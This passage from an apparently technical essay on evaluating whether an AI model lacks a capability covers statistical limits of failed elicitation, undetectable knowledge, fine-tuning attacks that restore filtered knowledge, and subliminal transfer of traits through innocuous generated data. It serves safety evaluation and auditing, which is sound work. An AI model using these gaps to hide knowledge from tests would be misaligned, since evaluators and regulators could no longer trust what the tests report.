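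A random sample can miss rare prompts that work, even when the stock of prompts includes them. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 brings out the knowledge every time. A sample of 300 random prompts has a 74% chance of including none of these. The 1% limit would still be correct, since the average success rate is 0.1%, but a user who learned which prompts work could succeed on every attempt.

A set of 300 attempts is not always equivalent to 300 independent trials. If the laboratory sampled ten answers to each of 30 questions, and the model tends to get a given question right either every time or never, the attempts are closer to 30 independent trials. The upper limit is then nearly 10%.

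### From a success rate to a probability

The "95%" means that a model with a success rate of 1% or more would fail all 299 attempts less than 5% of the time. A regulator could easily misread it as the probability that the model lacks the knowledge. To calculate the probability that this model has the knowledge, the laboratory also needs a prior, which is the probability it would have given before testing.

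Suppose the prior is 0.3 and searches never produce false positives. The laboratory runs five independent searches, each with a detection probability of 0.6, and none finds anything.

It may help to imagine 1,000 models in the same position. The knowledge is present in 300 and absent from 700. Each search misses 40% of the models that have it, so all five miss

300 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 3

of them. That leaves about 703 models with a clean record, of which 3 have the knowledge, or 0.4%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in general form. If *r* is the prior, *d* the detection probability and *k* the number of failed searches, the probability that the knowledge is present is

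*r*(1 − *d*)*ᵏ* / [*r*(1 − *d*)*ᵏ* + 1 − *r*]

On these assumptions, failed elicitation is strong evidence. Five failed searches, each only mediocre, reduce the probability that the model has the knowledge from 30% to less than 0.5%, and another five would reduce it to about one in 22,000.

### A floor that more searches cannot lower

The calculation assumes that every search has a 60% chance of finding the knowledge, whatever form it takes. As earlier sections explained, this may not hold, because the model might use the knowledge without being able to state it, or hold it in a form that no probe in use can read. Suppose that, if the knowledge is present, there is a 20% chance that it is in a form none of the laboratory's tests could reveal. We call this probability the undetectable share, *u*, so *u* = 0.2.

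Of the 300 models with the knowledge, 60 now hold it in such a form. The five searches miss all 60, along with about 2 of the other 240. About 762 models have a clean record, and 62 of them have the knowledge, which is 8.2%. Further searches can catch the last 2 but none of the 60. However long the laboratory continues, it can't get below

60 / (60 + 700) = 7.9%

In symbols, the chance that *k* searches all miss knowledge that is present is

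*M* = *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *d*)*ᵏ*

and the probability that the knowledge is present is *rM*/(*rM* + 1 − *r*). As *k* grows, (1 − *d*)*ᵏ* shrinks towards zero and *M* shrinks towards *u*, which leaves a floor of

*ru* / (*ru* + 1 − *r*)

| Failed searches | Probability of knowledge if *u* = 0 | Probability of knowledge if *u* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 14.6% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 12.3% |
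| 3 | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 7.9% |

This floor is the main reason failed elicitation can't establish that a model lacks knowledge. The tests can rule out only the forms of knowledge they could have revealed. The laboratory started with odds of 3 to 7, and no number of failures can divide those odds by more than 1/*u*, which here is 5. If the regulator wants the probability below 1%, the undetectable share has to be below about 2.4%, and the laboratory has to give a reason to believe it is.

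The floor also depends on the prior. With the same undetectable share, a prior of 0.5 gives a floor of 16.7%, and a prior of 0.1 gives 2.2%. Evidence about the training data can lower the prior without further tests of the model.

The other way to lower the floor is to search differently. After five failures, if the model has the knowledge, there is a 96% chance that it is in a form this kind of search cannot detect. A sixth search of the same kind therefore has only about a 0.2% chance of finding anything. If the laboratory develops a new test with a 30% chance of revealing knowledge in those forms, that test has about a 2.4% chance of finding something, 12 times as high. If it fails too, the probability that the model has the knowledge falls to 6.0%, lower than any number of the old searches could bring it.

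The floor exists only if the tests have no chance of revealing some forms of the knowledge. If each search had a 1% chance of revealing them, repeated failures would eventually push the probability below the floor, but the laboratory would need more than 200 independent searches to get it below 1%.

### Toads that nobody heard

Other fields have dealt with imperfect searches for decades, and each has its own way of estimating the detection probability.

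Ecologists need it when they survey for animals, since a volunteer who hears no toads at a pond may have come on a quiet night. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, use repeat visits to the same sites. Let *ψ* be the share of sites where the species lives and *p* the chance of detecting it there on one visit. If volunteers hear toads on the second and fourth of five visits, toads must live at the site, and the probability of that record is

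*ψ*(1 − *p*)*p*(1 − *p*)*p*(1 − *p*)

If they hear nothing on all five visits, either they missed the toads every time or there were none, so the probability is

*ψ*(1 − *p*)⁵ + (1 − *ψ*)

The method finds the values of *ψ* and *p* that make all the records together most probable. Roughly, it uses the sites where somebody heard a toad at least once to estimate how often a visit misses toads that are there.

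In Maryland, volunteers visited 29 wetland sites an average of about nine times each, listening for three minutes per visit. They heard American toads at 10 sites, or 34%, but MacKenzie and colleagues estimated that toads lived at about 49%, with a standard error of around 13 points. For a small frog called the spring peeper, the estimate rose only from 83% to 85%, because the volunteers seldom missed it.

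The laboratory could treat each fact as a site and each wording of a question as a visit. Suppose it asks about each fact in five wordings and looks at the facts the model gets right at least once. If the model usually gets these right in only one wording, it probably knows other facts that all five wordings missed. If it usually gets them right in all five, it probably knows few others.

However, the method needs some successes. If the model fails every question in every wording, that record is equally probable whether the model knows nothing (*ψ* = 0) or the questions never work (*p* = 0), so it gives no estimate of either. MacKenzie and colleagues warn of a milder version of this problem when the detection probability is below 0.15 and there are fewer than seven visits. Their model lets detection vary with things an observer can measure, such as temperature, but they left unexplained differences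 between sites to later work. A fact that the model knows but no wording can bring out leaves the same record as a fact it never learned, so repeating the question cannot measure how common such facts are.

### An aircraft in an area already searched

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Investigators knew it had come down within 40 nautical miles of its last reported position, but four successive searches failed to find the wreckage. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they used those failures to calculate where to look next. They represented the possible crash sites by 75,000 points, each with a prior probability. They multiplied each point's prior by the chance that the searches would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. This is the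 same use of Bayes' rule as in the laboratory's case.

One of the failed searches had listened for the two acoustic beacons on the flight recorders. Stone and colleagues gave the ships a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres. They allowed no higher figure because estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. Data from earlier crashes suggested that each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving. If the two beacons' fates were unrelated, the chance of hearing at least one was

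0.8² × (1 − 0.1²) + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.92

If they were mounted so close together that both would survive or neither would, the detection probability was only 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Stone and colleagues gave the second possibility three times the weight of the first, which made the overall probability 0.77.

To see the effect, take an area within range of the ships that had a 30% chance of containing the wreck, and suppose the ships listened nowhere else. After the failed search, its probability is

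0.3 × 0.23 / (0.3 × 0.23 + 0.7) ≈ 9.0%

Multiplying by 0.23 again after a second pass would be a mistake, because a beacon that made no sound on the first pass may have been dead. If the beacons survived or failed together, there was a 0.2 chance that both were dead. That 0.2 is an undetectable share for any search that relies on listening, so repeated passes cannot lower the area's probability below 7.9%, the same floor as for the materials model.

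Stone and colleagues made a much larger allowance for the search of the sea surface in the first days after the crash. They thought it unlikely that a search as good as their figures implied would find no debris for almost six days. They therefore gave a probability of 0.7 that the search had been ineffective for reasons they did not know. If *q* was the calculated chance of missing debris from a given point, they used

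0.7 + 0.3*q*

instead. This is the formula for *M* with an undetectable share of 0.7. Even if *q* were zero, the failure would lower a 30% probability only to 23%.

The next search used different technology and started near the middle of their map. It found the wreckage within a week, in an area that the ships had thoroughly covered while listening for the beacons. When investigators connected one recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that the searchers would not have found the aircraft if they had assumed it couldn't be in an area already searched. Stone and colleagues had also prepared a map based on the assumption that both beacons were dead, and the wreck lay in one of its most probable areas. They write that it would have been better to calculate the probabilities of beacon failure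 and of each location together.

A laboratory with no direct evidence for its undetectable share can state a subjective figure, as in the surface search. If the regulator disagrees with the figure, it can recalculate, which isn't possible if the laboratory has assumed zero without saying so.

### Certifying a herd, or a list of facts

A vet who tests a sample of cattle and finds no infection faces much the same question as the laboratory. In *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, Cameron and Baldock (1998) note that most earlier surveys assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both, and they give a formula that assumes neither. AusVet's online calculator, *1-Stage Freedom analysis*, uses this formula. Its inputs are the population size, the number of animals tested, the number that tested positive, the test's accuracy and the "design prevalence".

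The design prevalence is the lowest level of infection that the survey is designed to detect. Green describes it as a worst-case minimum in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*. The survey tests whether infection has reached that level, because no realistic sample could show that a large herd has no infected animals.

The laboratory's 1,000 psychology facts can take the place of the herd, with a fact counting as "infected" if the model knows it. Suppose a single question about a known fact succeeds 60% of the time. Using an approximation from Sergeant, the chance of at least one success is

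1 − (1 − 0.6 × *n*/1,000)*ᶜ*

where *n* is the number of randomly chosen facts tested and *c* is the number the model knows. If the model knows ten, the laboratory has to test 432 facts to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the model knows just one, testing all 1,000 gives only a 60% chance. The chance of catching it passes 95% only when the model knows at least four facts, since 1 − 0.4³ is 94% and 1 − 0.4⁴ is 97%. So one question about every fact can support the claim that the model knows fewer than four of them, but not the claim that it knows none.

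USDA APHIS, the US agency for animal and plant health, warns that a testing procedure designed to give almost no false positives will miss more infections, and that the sample size has to allow for this. Similarly, if the laboratory counts a correct answer only if the model repeats it, to exclude lucky guesses, its detection probability falls from 0.6 to 0.36.

Vets usually estimate a test's detection rate, which they call its sensitivity, by trying it on animals whose condition they already know. Because that rate is uncertain, Johnson, Su and colleagues (2004) and Green both use a range of possible values instead of a single number. Green notes that this is likely to increase the required sample.

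### Positive controls

To measure its detection probability in the same way, the laboratory needs positive controls, meaning knowledge it is sure the model has. It could teach a copy of the materials model 20 invented facts and give the copy to testers who don't know the facts. If the testers find 18, they have missed 10%.

Twenty facts are not many, though, and the true miss rate could be higher. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate *m* at which 20 facts would produce two or fewer misses just 5% of the time:

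(1 − *m*)²⁰ + 20*m*(1 − *m*)¹⁹ + 190*m*²(1 − *m*)¹⁸ = 0.05

The solution is about 0.28, so a result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a search that misses about 28% of what is there. With a prior of 30%, one failed search lowers the probability that the model has the knowledge to 4.1% if the miss rate is 10%, but only to 10.7% if it is 28%.

To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the testers would have to find 59 planted facts without missing any. To show that it is below the 2.4% needed for a final probability under 1%, they would have to find 126 without missing any. A laboratory with a good automatic test could run that many tests, but one that relies on interviews by specialists probably could not.

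Adding controls makes the estimate more precise only for facts like the planted ones. Those facts may be easier to find than a preference the materials model learned from thousands of referee reports.

The laboratory can reduce this problem by planting knowledge in several forms, such as facts that a document states outright, facts that the copy must infer from scattered hints, and habits that no document describes. It should report each form separately. If the testers find 20 out of 20 stated facts and none of 20 scattered ones, the average detection rate is 50%, but that figure describes neither kind of fact. The failure on scattered facts would be direct evidence of an undetectable, or nearly undetectable, share. Even if the testers succeeded on every planted form, they could still miss forms that nobody thought to plant.

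The search for Flight 447 had both useful and misleading controls. During the sonar searches, operators detected objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, which was good evidence that the sonar could detect a field of wreckage. The survival record of beacons in earlier crashes was also a control. As far as anyone knows, it was correct as an average, but the searchers could not use it to determine whether these two beacons had survived.

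### When five searches count as one

The fall from 30% to 0.4% assumes that the five searches are independent. Five searches by one team with one method rarely are, because whatever makes the first fail will probably make the others fail too. The team may share a mistaken idea of what the model's knowledge would look like. It may also use the same marking program, fine-tuning settings or opening instructions every time.

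In the extreme case, the five searches always succeed or fail together. They then provide as much evidence as a single search, and the probability of knowledge is 14.6%. If the laboratory gives this possibility three times as much weight as full independence, as Stone and colleagues did with the beacons, the chance that all five searches miss knowledge that is present is

0.25 × 0.4⁵ + 0.75 × 0.4 ≈ 0.30

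and the probability of knowledge is 11.5%. That is about 26 times the figure for independent searches, although the test results are the same.

Sergeant's guide multiplies the miss rates of different surveys only when the surveys cover different animals or herds. When two surveys cover the same herds, it first uses one survey's results to revise the probability that each herd is infected, then calculates how much the other survey adds.

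Positive controls let the laboratory measure how often the methods miss the same facts, provided it records which facts each method missed. Suppose prompting and fine-tuning each miss 40 of 100 planted facts. If the methods were independent, they would both miss about 16 facts. If they actually both miss 35, fine-tuning found only 5 of the 40 facts that prompting missed, a detection rate of 12.5%, compared with 60% across all 100 facts. With a prior of 0.3, failures by both methods would lower the probability that the model knows a fact to 13.0%, compared with 6.4% if the methods were independent.

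A second team helps most if it works differently from the first, writing its own questions before seeing the first team's and using its own marking and training code. Even then, both teams may have learned the same techniques from the same papers. If neither has a way to detect knowledge a model can't put into words, both will miss it.

### How many attempts published claims need

Some published claims that a model lacks a capability fall short even by the simplest calculation, an upper limit on the model's success rate. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat such a claim as a hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold *p*₀, runs *n* independent trials and counts the successes. The evaluator may conclude that the model's true success rate is below *p*₀ only if a model with a rate of exactly *p*₀ would rarely succeed so few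 times.

When they applied this test to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations that reported a capability as absent were underpowered, meaning they used too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. For example, 50 attempts without a success give an upper limit of 5.8% on the success rate. A developer can't use that result to claim a rate below 1%, though the true rate might be that low.

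Part of the reason may be that testers lack the resources a good estimate needs. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which builds a mathematical model of capability testing over time, identifies competition between AI laboratories and uncertainty about the pace of progress as barriers, either of which can prevent testers from building up those resources.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi suggest saving trials with a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the results after each attempt and stops once they are clear enough. They report that it gives the same guarantees as a fixed-length test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Suppose the laboratory accepts a 5% risk of clearing a model with a success rate of 1%, and a 5% risk of failing to clear one with a rate of 0.1%. A fixed-length test needs 628 attempts and clears the model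 if no more than two succeed. A sequential test compares how probable the results so far would be at each rate, and stops when they are 19 times as probable at one rate as at the other. If every attempt fails, it clears the model after 326 attempts. Each success adds about 255 to the number of attempts needed to clear it.

The laboratory has to fix the stopping rule before it begins. If it restarts the count whenever it decides that a success was a marking error, the guarantee no longer holds.

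Claims about many subjects need more care. At a threshold of 1%, one subject takes 299 failures. If the laboratory tested 1,000 subjects this way, and the model's true success rate on every one was exactly 1%, about 50 subjects would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive for this setting, divides the permitted 5% error by the number of subjects. Each subject then has to meet a limit of 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, and the number of failures it needs is

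ln 0.00005 / ln 0.99 ≈ 986

Each subject needs only 3.3 times as many attempts, because the chance of an unbroken run of failures shrinks quickly as the run gets longer. The total for all 1,000 subjects rises from 299,000 attempts to 986,000. The other correction, named after the statistician R. J. Simes, is less strict but requires an assumption about how the results for different subjects are related.

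The laboratory needs the correction if it plans to publish a list of the subjects that passed, because one wrong entry makes the list wrong. If it will claim only that the model is below the threshold on all 1,000 subjects, and will drop the whole claim if any subject fails, 299 attempts per subject are enough. That claim is false if even one subject is at or above the threshold, and such a subject has less than a 5% chance of passing. In both cases, extra attempts reduce the risk that a subject passes by chance but don't change the undetectable share.

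An outside reader can calculate the 3/*n* limit from the number of attempts alone, but needs to know how the testers worked to estimate a detection probability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on tests of chemical and biological knowledge and found that detailed lists of elicitation conditions and examples of test material were among the weaker items in all of them. The materials laboratory should publish both, along with the facts it planted, which of them each method missed, and the prior and undetectable share it assumed. A regulator who thinks the undetectable share is 0.4 instead of 0.2 can then calculate that the floor is 14.6%.

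## Checking what the model was trained on

The laboratory could also support its claim without asking the materials model anything. A model learns from its training data, so if the data contained nothing about psychology, the model had nothing to learn the subject from. This is the provenance argument, where provenance means the record of what data went into a model and where that data came from.

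If nothing in a model's training could have taught it a fact, we can be confident that it doesn't know that fact. Similarly, we can be confident that a child who has never heard or read any Portuguese doesn't speak it, without testing her in every possible way. A search of the model can fail because the searchers chose the wrong method, but that mistake doesn't affect the evidence from training. This evidence also applies to knowledge in forms that no prompt or probe could reveal, which failed tests can't rule out.

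It rests on three assumptions:

1. The record is complete. It includes the weights that training started from and every later round of training.
2. The filter is accurate, so no document that teaches the subject got through.
3. The model could not infer the subject from the documents that remained.

The second assumption is hard to meet at the scale of modern training data. Suppose the raw data has 50 million documents, 100,000 of which discuss how people think. A filter that catches 99% of those would still miss 1,000. The third assumption is even harder to check, since GPT-3.5 could name Paris after training only on the city's distances from other cities.

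### Models that should know nothing after a chosen date

Vintage models, whose developers want to exclude everything after a certain date, are a good test of the first two assumptions because the third is safe for many facts. For example, nobody could have deduced from the books of 1913 who would be president of the United States in 1936. If a model with a 1913 cutoff knows this, something went wrong with the record or the filter.

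Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of English text, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's libraries. They removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' names, web addresses and lines crediting editors. They also built the model's token vocabulary from the old text alone.

Teaching the model to answer questions also risked exposing it to modern material, because ready-made examples come from the present. Luo and colleagues therefore required every example answer to use only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the". A program discarded any answer that broke this rule. Modern AI still had some influence, because Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions, which people then reviewed, and an AI judge helped choose which examples to keep.

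To look for leaks, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. Their first measure was surprise, the number of bits per byte that the model needs to encode a description of an event and its year:

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes

The base model's surprise averaged 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, while a modern Llama model's stayed roughly flat over the centuries. This suggests that the cutoff is real, but Luo and colleagues say the measure can't rule out leakage. One reason is that it is an average. If the model knew 1% of later events perfectly, its average surprise for those events would fall by only about 1%.

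Their second measure was recall. They described 1,744 of the events and asked each model what each one was and when it happened. The strict score requires the correct year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed score requires only the detail.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
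| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900, after instruction tuning | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, after instruction tuning | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930, base version | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie-1930, after instruction tuning | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Events from a model's own period serve as positive controls for later ones. TimeCapsuleLLM showed the least sign of leakage, but its result is also the least informative. It recalled almost nothing from its own period, so the test would probably have missed a leak. TypewriterLM got one of 1,168 later events right by the strict standard. If it recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, about 6% of the time, that one success suggests that around 16 events leaked. This estimate is very rough, and the true number could be higher because a leaked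 event probably appears in fewer training documents than one from the model's own period.

Training Talkie-1930 to answer questions raised its strict score on earlier events from 2.9% to 34.5%. On the relaxed score, the number of later events it recalled rose from about three to about nine. The training may have elicited leaked knowledge that the base version didn't show, but it also used modern AI, which could have introduced some of that knowledge.

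### How modern knowledge gets into old text

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library catalogues, which may list a journal or series under the year its first volume appeared. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so later volumes passed the filter, including one that described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, and its later volumes gave an earlier version of the model information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They have not traced a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

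Talkie-1930 has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes vintage models as "contamination-free by construction", but it also shows how hard this is to achieve. Levine and colleagues had run a filter for phrases too modern for their date, yet when asked who was president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. The post attributes this answer to the 13-billion-weight model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. It also reports that the larger model has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

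They say such text gets in mainly when a modern document carries the wrong date or an old book includes a later editor's introduction or footnotes. The AI systems that transcribe scanned pages most accurately also sometimes insert modern facts. Scanning can add text too. According to Luo and colleagues, a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the words "Digitized by Google".

Information from after a model's cutoff can also enter through later training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and the smaller version then wrote in the numbered lists of modern web articles. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in the ChronoGPT models, which have yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. GPT-4.1 screened the example conversations, and the researchers kept only those it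 classified with full confidence as needing no knowledge from after 1999. They admit that such a filter is imperfect.

As a check, He and colleagues gave each model a list of three successive presidents and asked for the next one. Across all the cutoffs, the models named 67 of the 83 presidents elected by their cutoff and none of the 73 elected later. This failure is much better controlled than TimeCapsuleLLM's, because the models usually answered correctly when they should have known the answer. But presidents are among the most frequently mentioned people in any news archive, so the result provides little evidence about whether more obscure facts leaked.

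The materials laboratory would face similar problems. It might approve a metallurgy journal as a source without noticing that the files include obituaries, letters to the editor and an editorial on why referees reject papers. These would teach the model about people, even though the source was accurately labeled.

### A Chinese model whose books had no dates

A vintage model is harder to build when nobody has recorded when the texts were written. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model with 983 million weights that was meant to know only Chinese texts composed before 1840. The collections listed each book's title and at most its dynasty. Liu's first attempt dated many books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting data had very little text from after 1644 but included material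 from the twentieth century.

Liu exposed the mistake by listing the names of successive reigns up to the one current in 1840 and letting the model continue. The model's most likely next character was the first character of the following reign's name, and that reign started in 1851.

Liu then had an AI model date each remaining book from its title, catalogue entry, length and first 160 characters, except for books in four large religious canons. Rules removed suspicious books and paragraphs. The new data had 12,262 books and 1.28 billion characters. One late reign name appeared 2,633 times in the old data and never in the new data. As Liu points out, the cleaning rules deleted paragraphs containing that name, so its absence shows only that the rules ran.

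Liu therefore searched the training text again, looking for signs of later writing that the rules had not used. This search found at least four whole books that seem to date from after 1840, prefaces from the 1840s, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. By then the reign-name test no longer found a problem, and none of Liu's other tests of the model would have detected this material.

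Those tests did respond to larger changes. Liu measured how surprising two histories compiled after the cutoff were to each model, relative to a modern model. For Lüshi-1840, this relative surprise was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. Liu also trained smaller models with and without later court records and books, which made up 2.7% of the larger dataset. The rise was 33% without these texts and 16% with them. The four late books made up only 0.05% of the data.

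A rise in surprise doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on later text. SikuGPT's developers started with a model of modern Chinese and trained it further on an eighteenth-century library, yet its relative surprise still rose by 20%, starting in the 1820s. The test measures a model's knowledge of the sources behind a history, and that knowledge can fade after a certain date even without a training cutoff.

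### Guessing well without having seen the answer

A model can also appear to have a leak when it has none. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models whether the US economy had grown by more than 2% in a given quarter, and supplied only the date. They scored each model by how often it rated a strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing would score about 0.5. A ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 overall, and about 0.6 on quarters it could not have known about. It may have learned that certain kinds of date tend to go with growth.

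Comparing that model with chance could have suggested that it was trained on data from after the events it was predicting. Arunkumar and colleagues instead compared modern models with ones that could not have known the outcomes. For each quarter, they used the ChronoGPT model whose training data ended before that quarter. Together, these models scored 0.48. The modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of the seven were still clearly ahead after a correction for multiple comparisons. The materials laboratory's comparison model serves the same purpose.

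Another kind of test uses a model's probabilities to infer whether a particular document was in its training data. The idea is that a model assigns fairly high probabilities to even the least likely words of a familiar document. Arunkumar and colleagues could check this for OLMo-2 because its developers published an index of its main training data. They searched the index for 14-word passages from 416 US Federal Reserve documents, and found 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and none from 2023 onwards. The probability scores mostly reflected a document's age and type. Among documents of the same type and year, the scores did not reliably separate those in the training data from those that were not.

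The latest document found dated from November 2022, a year before the cutoff that OLMo-2's developers had stated. This discrepancy does not undermine a restriction claim, but it shows that a stated cutoff may be inaccurate for a particular kind of document. An exact search can also miss the same information in different words, and it requires access to the training data. Of the seven modern models in the study, only OLMo-2 had a documented cutoff, so an outsider could not make the provenance argument for the others.

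### Filtering out dual-use biology

*Deep Ignorance* tests more directly whether filtering can support a restriction claim, because O'Brien and colleagues removed a subject from the training data and then tried hard to restore the models' knowledge of it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without.

The filter has two stages. The first looks for terms on a list that an AI model compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. About 92% of the documents in the main training data passed this stage and went straight into training. In the second stage, a small classifier reads each remaining document and decides whether to keep it. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

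The second stage can keep harmless documents that the word list flagged, but it can't catch anything the list missed. If the list flags 98% of the unwanted documents and the classifier correctly rejects 95% of those, the whole filter removes 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, of the unwanted documents. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much, so their strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, including 8.4% of the main training data. Their weak filter used the classifier only on data for the last part of training.

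The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject, with no visible loss of other abilities. They withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas safety measures applied to finished models usually fail within several hundred steps. This resistance is the most useful result for a restriction claim. Deeb and Roger found that when unlearning only hides knowledge, fine-tuning on some facts can quickly bring back others. A model that has to learn a subject from the beginning needs much more training, and these models behaved as if they had to do so.

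This result comes from small models, and even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the main test, where guessing gives 25%. The filtered protein models described earlier recovered much more easily, so resistance may depend on the subject and the type of model.

The filtered models could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. But no defence O'Brien and colleagues tried resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

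### A preference that passed through lists of numbers

All the filters so far look for content that a person or a program can recognise. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a preference from data that doesn't seem to mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes their procedure:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of numbers.
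2. They delete any answer with a visible reference to cats.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "845, 778, 982" as an example of the lists and "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of a student's output afterwards.

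Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting weights that teacher and student share. A simplified version of the reasoning runs as follows. Let the teacher's weights be the student's plus a small change *d*. On any input, their outputs then differ by about *Jd*, where *J* records how strongly each weight affects the output. A small training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's changes the student's weights by

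*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

where *η* is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The part of this change that lies in the teacher's direction is proportional to

*s* · *d* = *η* |*Jd*|²

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it where it was, and can bring along whatever else the change *d* does. If the student started from unrelated weights, the calculation would not apply. Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between models that had started separately.

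Later work disputes that condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or design. It also reports that the effect occurs without low-rank adapters (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that changes only a small set of added weights. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to that method. Until researchers settle the question, a laboratory can't assume that data generated by an unrelated teacher is safe.

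The student may also acquire traits that differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can acquire related preferences, so a test for the teacher's preference can miss some of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that some abilities can pass to the student too.

These experiments don't show that lists of numbers could teach the materials model how people think, because a preference for cats contains far less information than a course in psychology. But a preference for the kind of report that reviewers approve is about as simple as a preference for cats. Suppose the laboratory had a general-purpose chatbot write 100,000 practice problems about alloys. Even if the problems contained nothing about people, the materials model might pick up some of the chatbot's habits of pleasing its readers. The record therefore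 has to list which models wrote, rewrote or selected any of the data. The laboratory can avoid this risk by training from random weights on data that no such model produced. If it starts from someone else's model, the data used to train that model can affect the result too.

### What each kind of evidence can miss

A check of the data and a test of the model fail in different circumstances:

| Problem | Checking the data | Testing the model |
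|---|---|---|
| A source has the wrong date or label | Misses it if the auditors read only labels | Can reveal it if the model learned enough |
| A few stray notes get through | Can find them with a good search | Usually misses them |
| The model infers something from permitted documents | Usually misses it | Can reveal it, given the right question |
| The model takes on a habit from generated data | Misses it in the text, though a full record gives warning | Can reveal it if someone tests for that habit |
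| The model has a skill it can't describe | Rules it out if nothing in the data could teach it | Often misses it |
| A customer supplies the knowledge later | Misses it | Reveals it only in tests with the same documents |

A correct answer about a later event is good evidence that a model knows about it, but a stray document in the training data is weaker evidence, because models fail to learn much of what they are trained on. Even the best vintage model in the recall test gave fully correct answers about only a third of the events from its own period. So if the data has a leak, the laboratory can no longer rely on provenance alone, but the leak doesn't prove the restriction claim false.

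Some errors affect both methods. If the laboratory's filter and its test questions come from the same list of topics, both will miss any topic that isn't on the list. O'Brien and colleagues took their filter's terms from documents that the makers of their main test had assembled, so the filter and the test may miss the same topics. Using one AI model for several jobs can also cause errors. In the TypewriterLM study, a Google model both chose the questions and marked the answers, which biased the test towards events that the Google model knew. Neither method is good at detecting what a model infers from scattered hints in permitted documents.

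How much this overlap matters depends on the numbers. In the last section's example, 700 of 1,000 models lacked the knowledge and 60 held it in a form that no test could reveal, so the probability of knowledge could not fall below 7.9%. Suppose the laboratory now audits the data, and the audit misses a source of the knowledge 10% of the time. If its misses are unrelated to those of the tests, it passes only 6 of the 60, and the probability falls to

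6 / (6 + 700) = 0.8%

which is below the regulator's 1%. But suppose 30 of the 60 had inferred the knowledge from permitted documents, where no audit would notice it. The audit then passes all 30 of those and 3 of the others, and the probability is 33/733, or 4.5%. The audit still helps, but much less than its 10% miss rate suggests.

### Using each to check the other

One surprising answer from a model can reveal a large error in the record of its training data. TypewriterLM was able to describe the Civil Rights Act because of a rule about dates that could have let in late volumes of any long-running series. If the materials model gives the correct reason why referees dislike long reports, the laboratory should search its data for the source, then for every other document that got in the same way.

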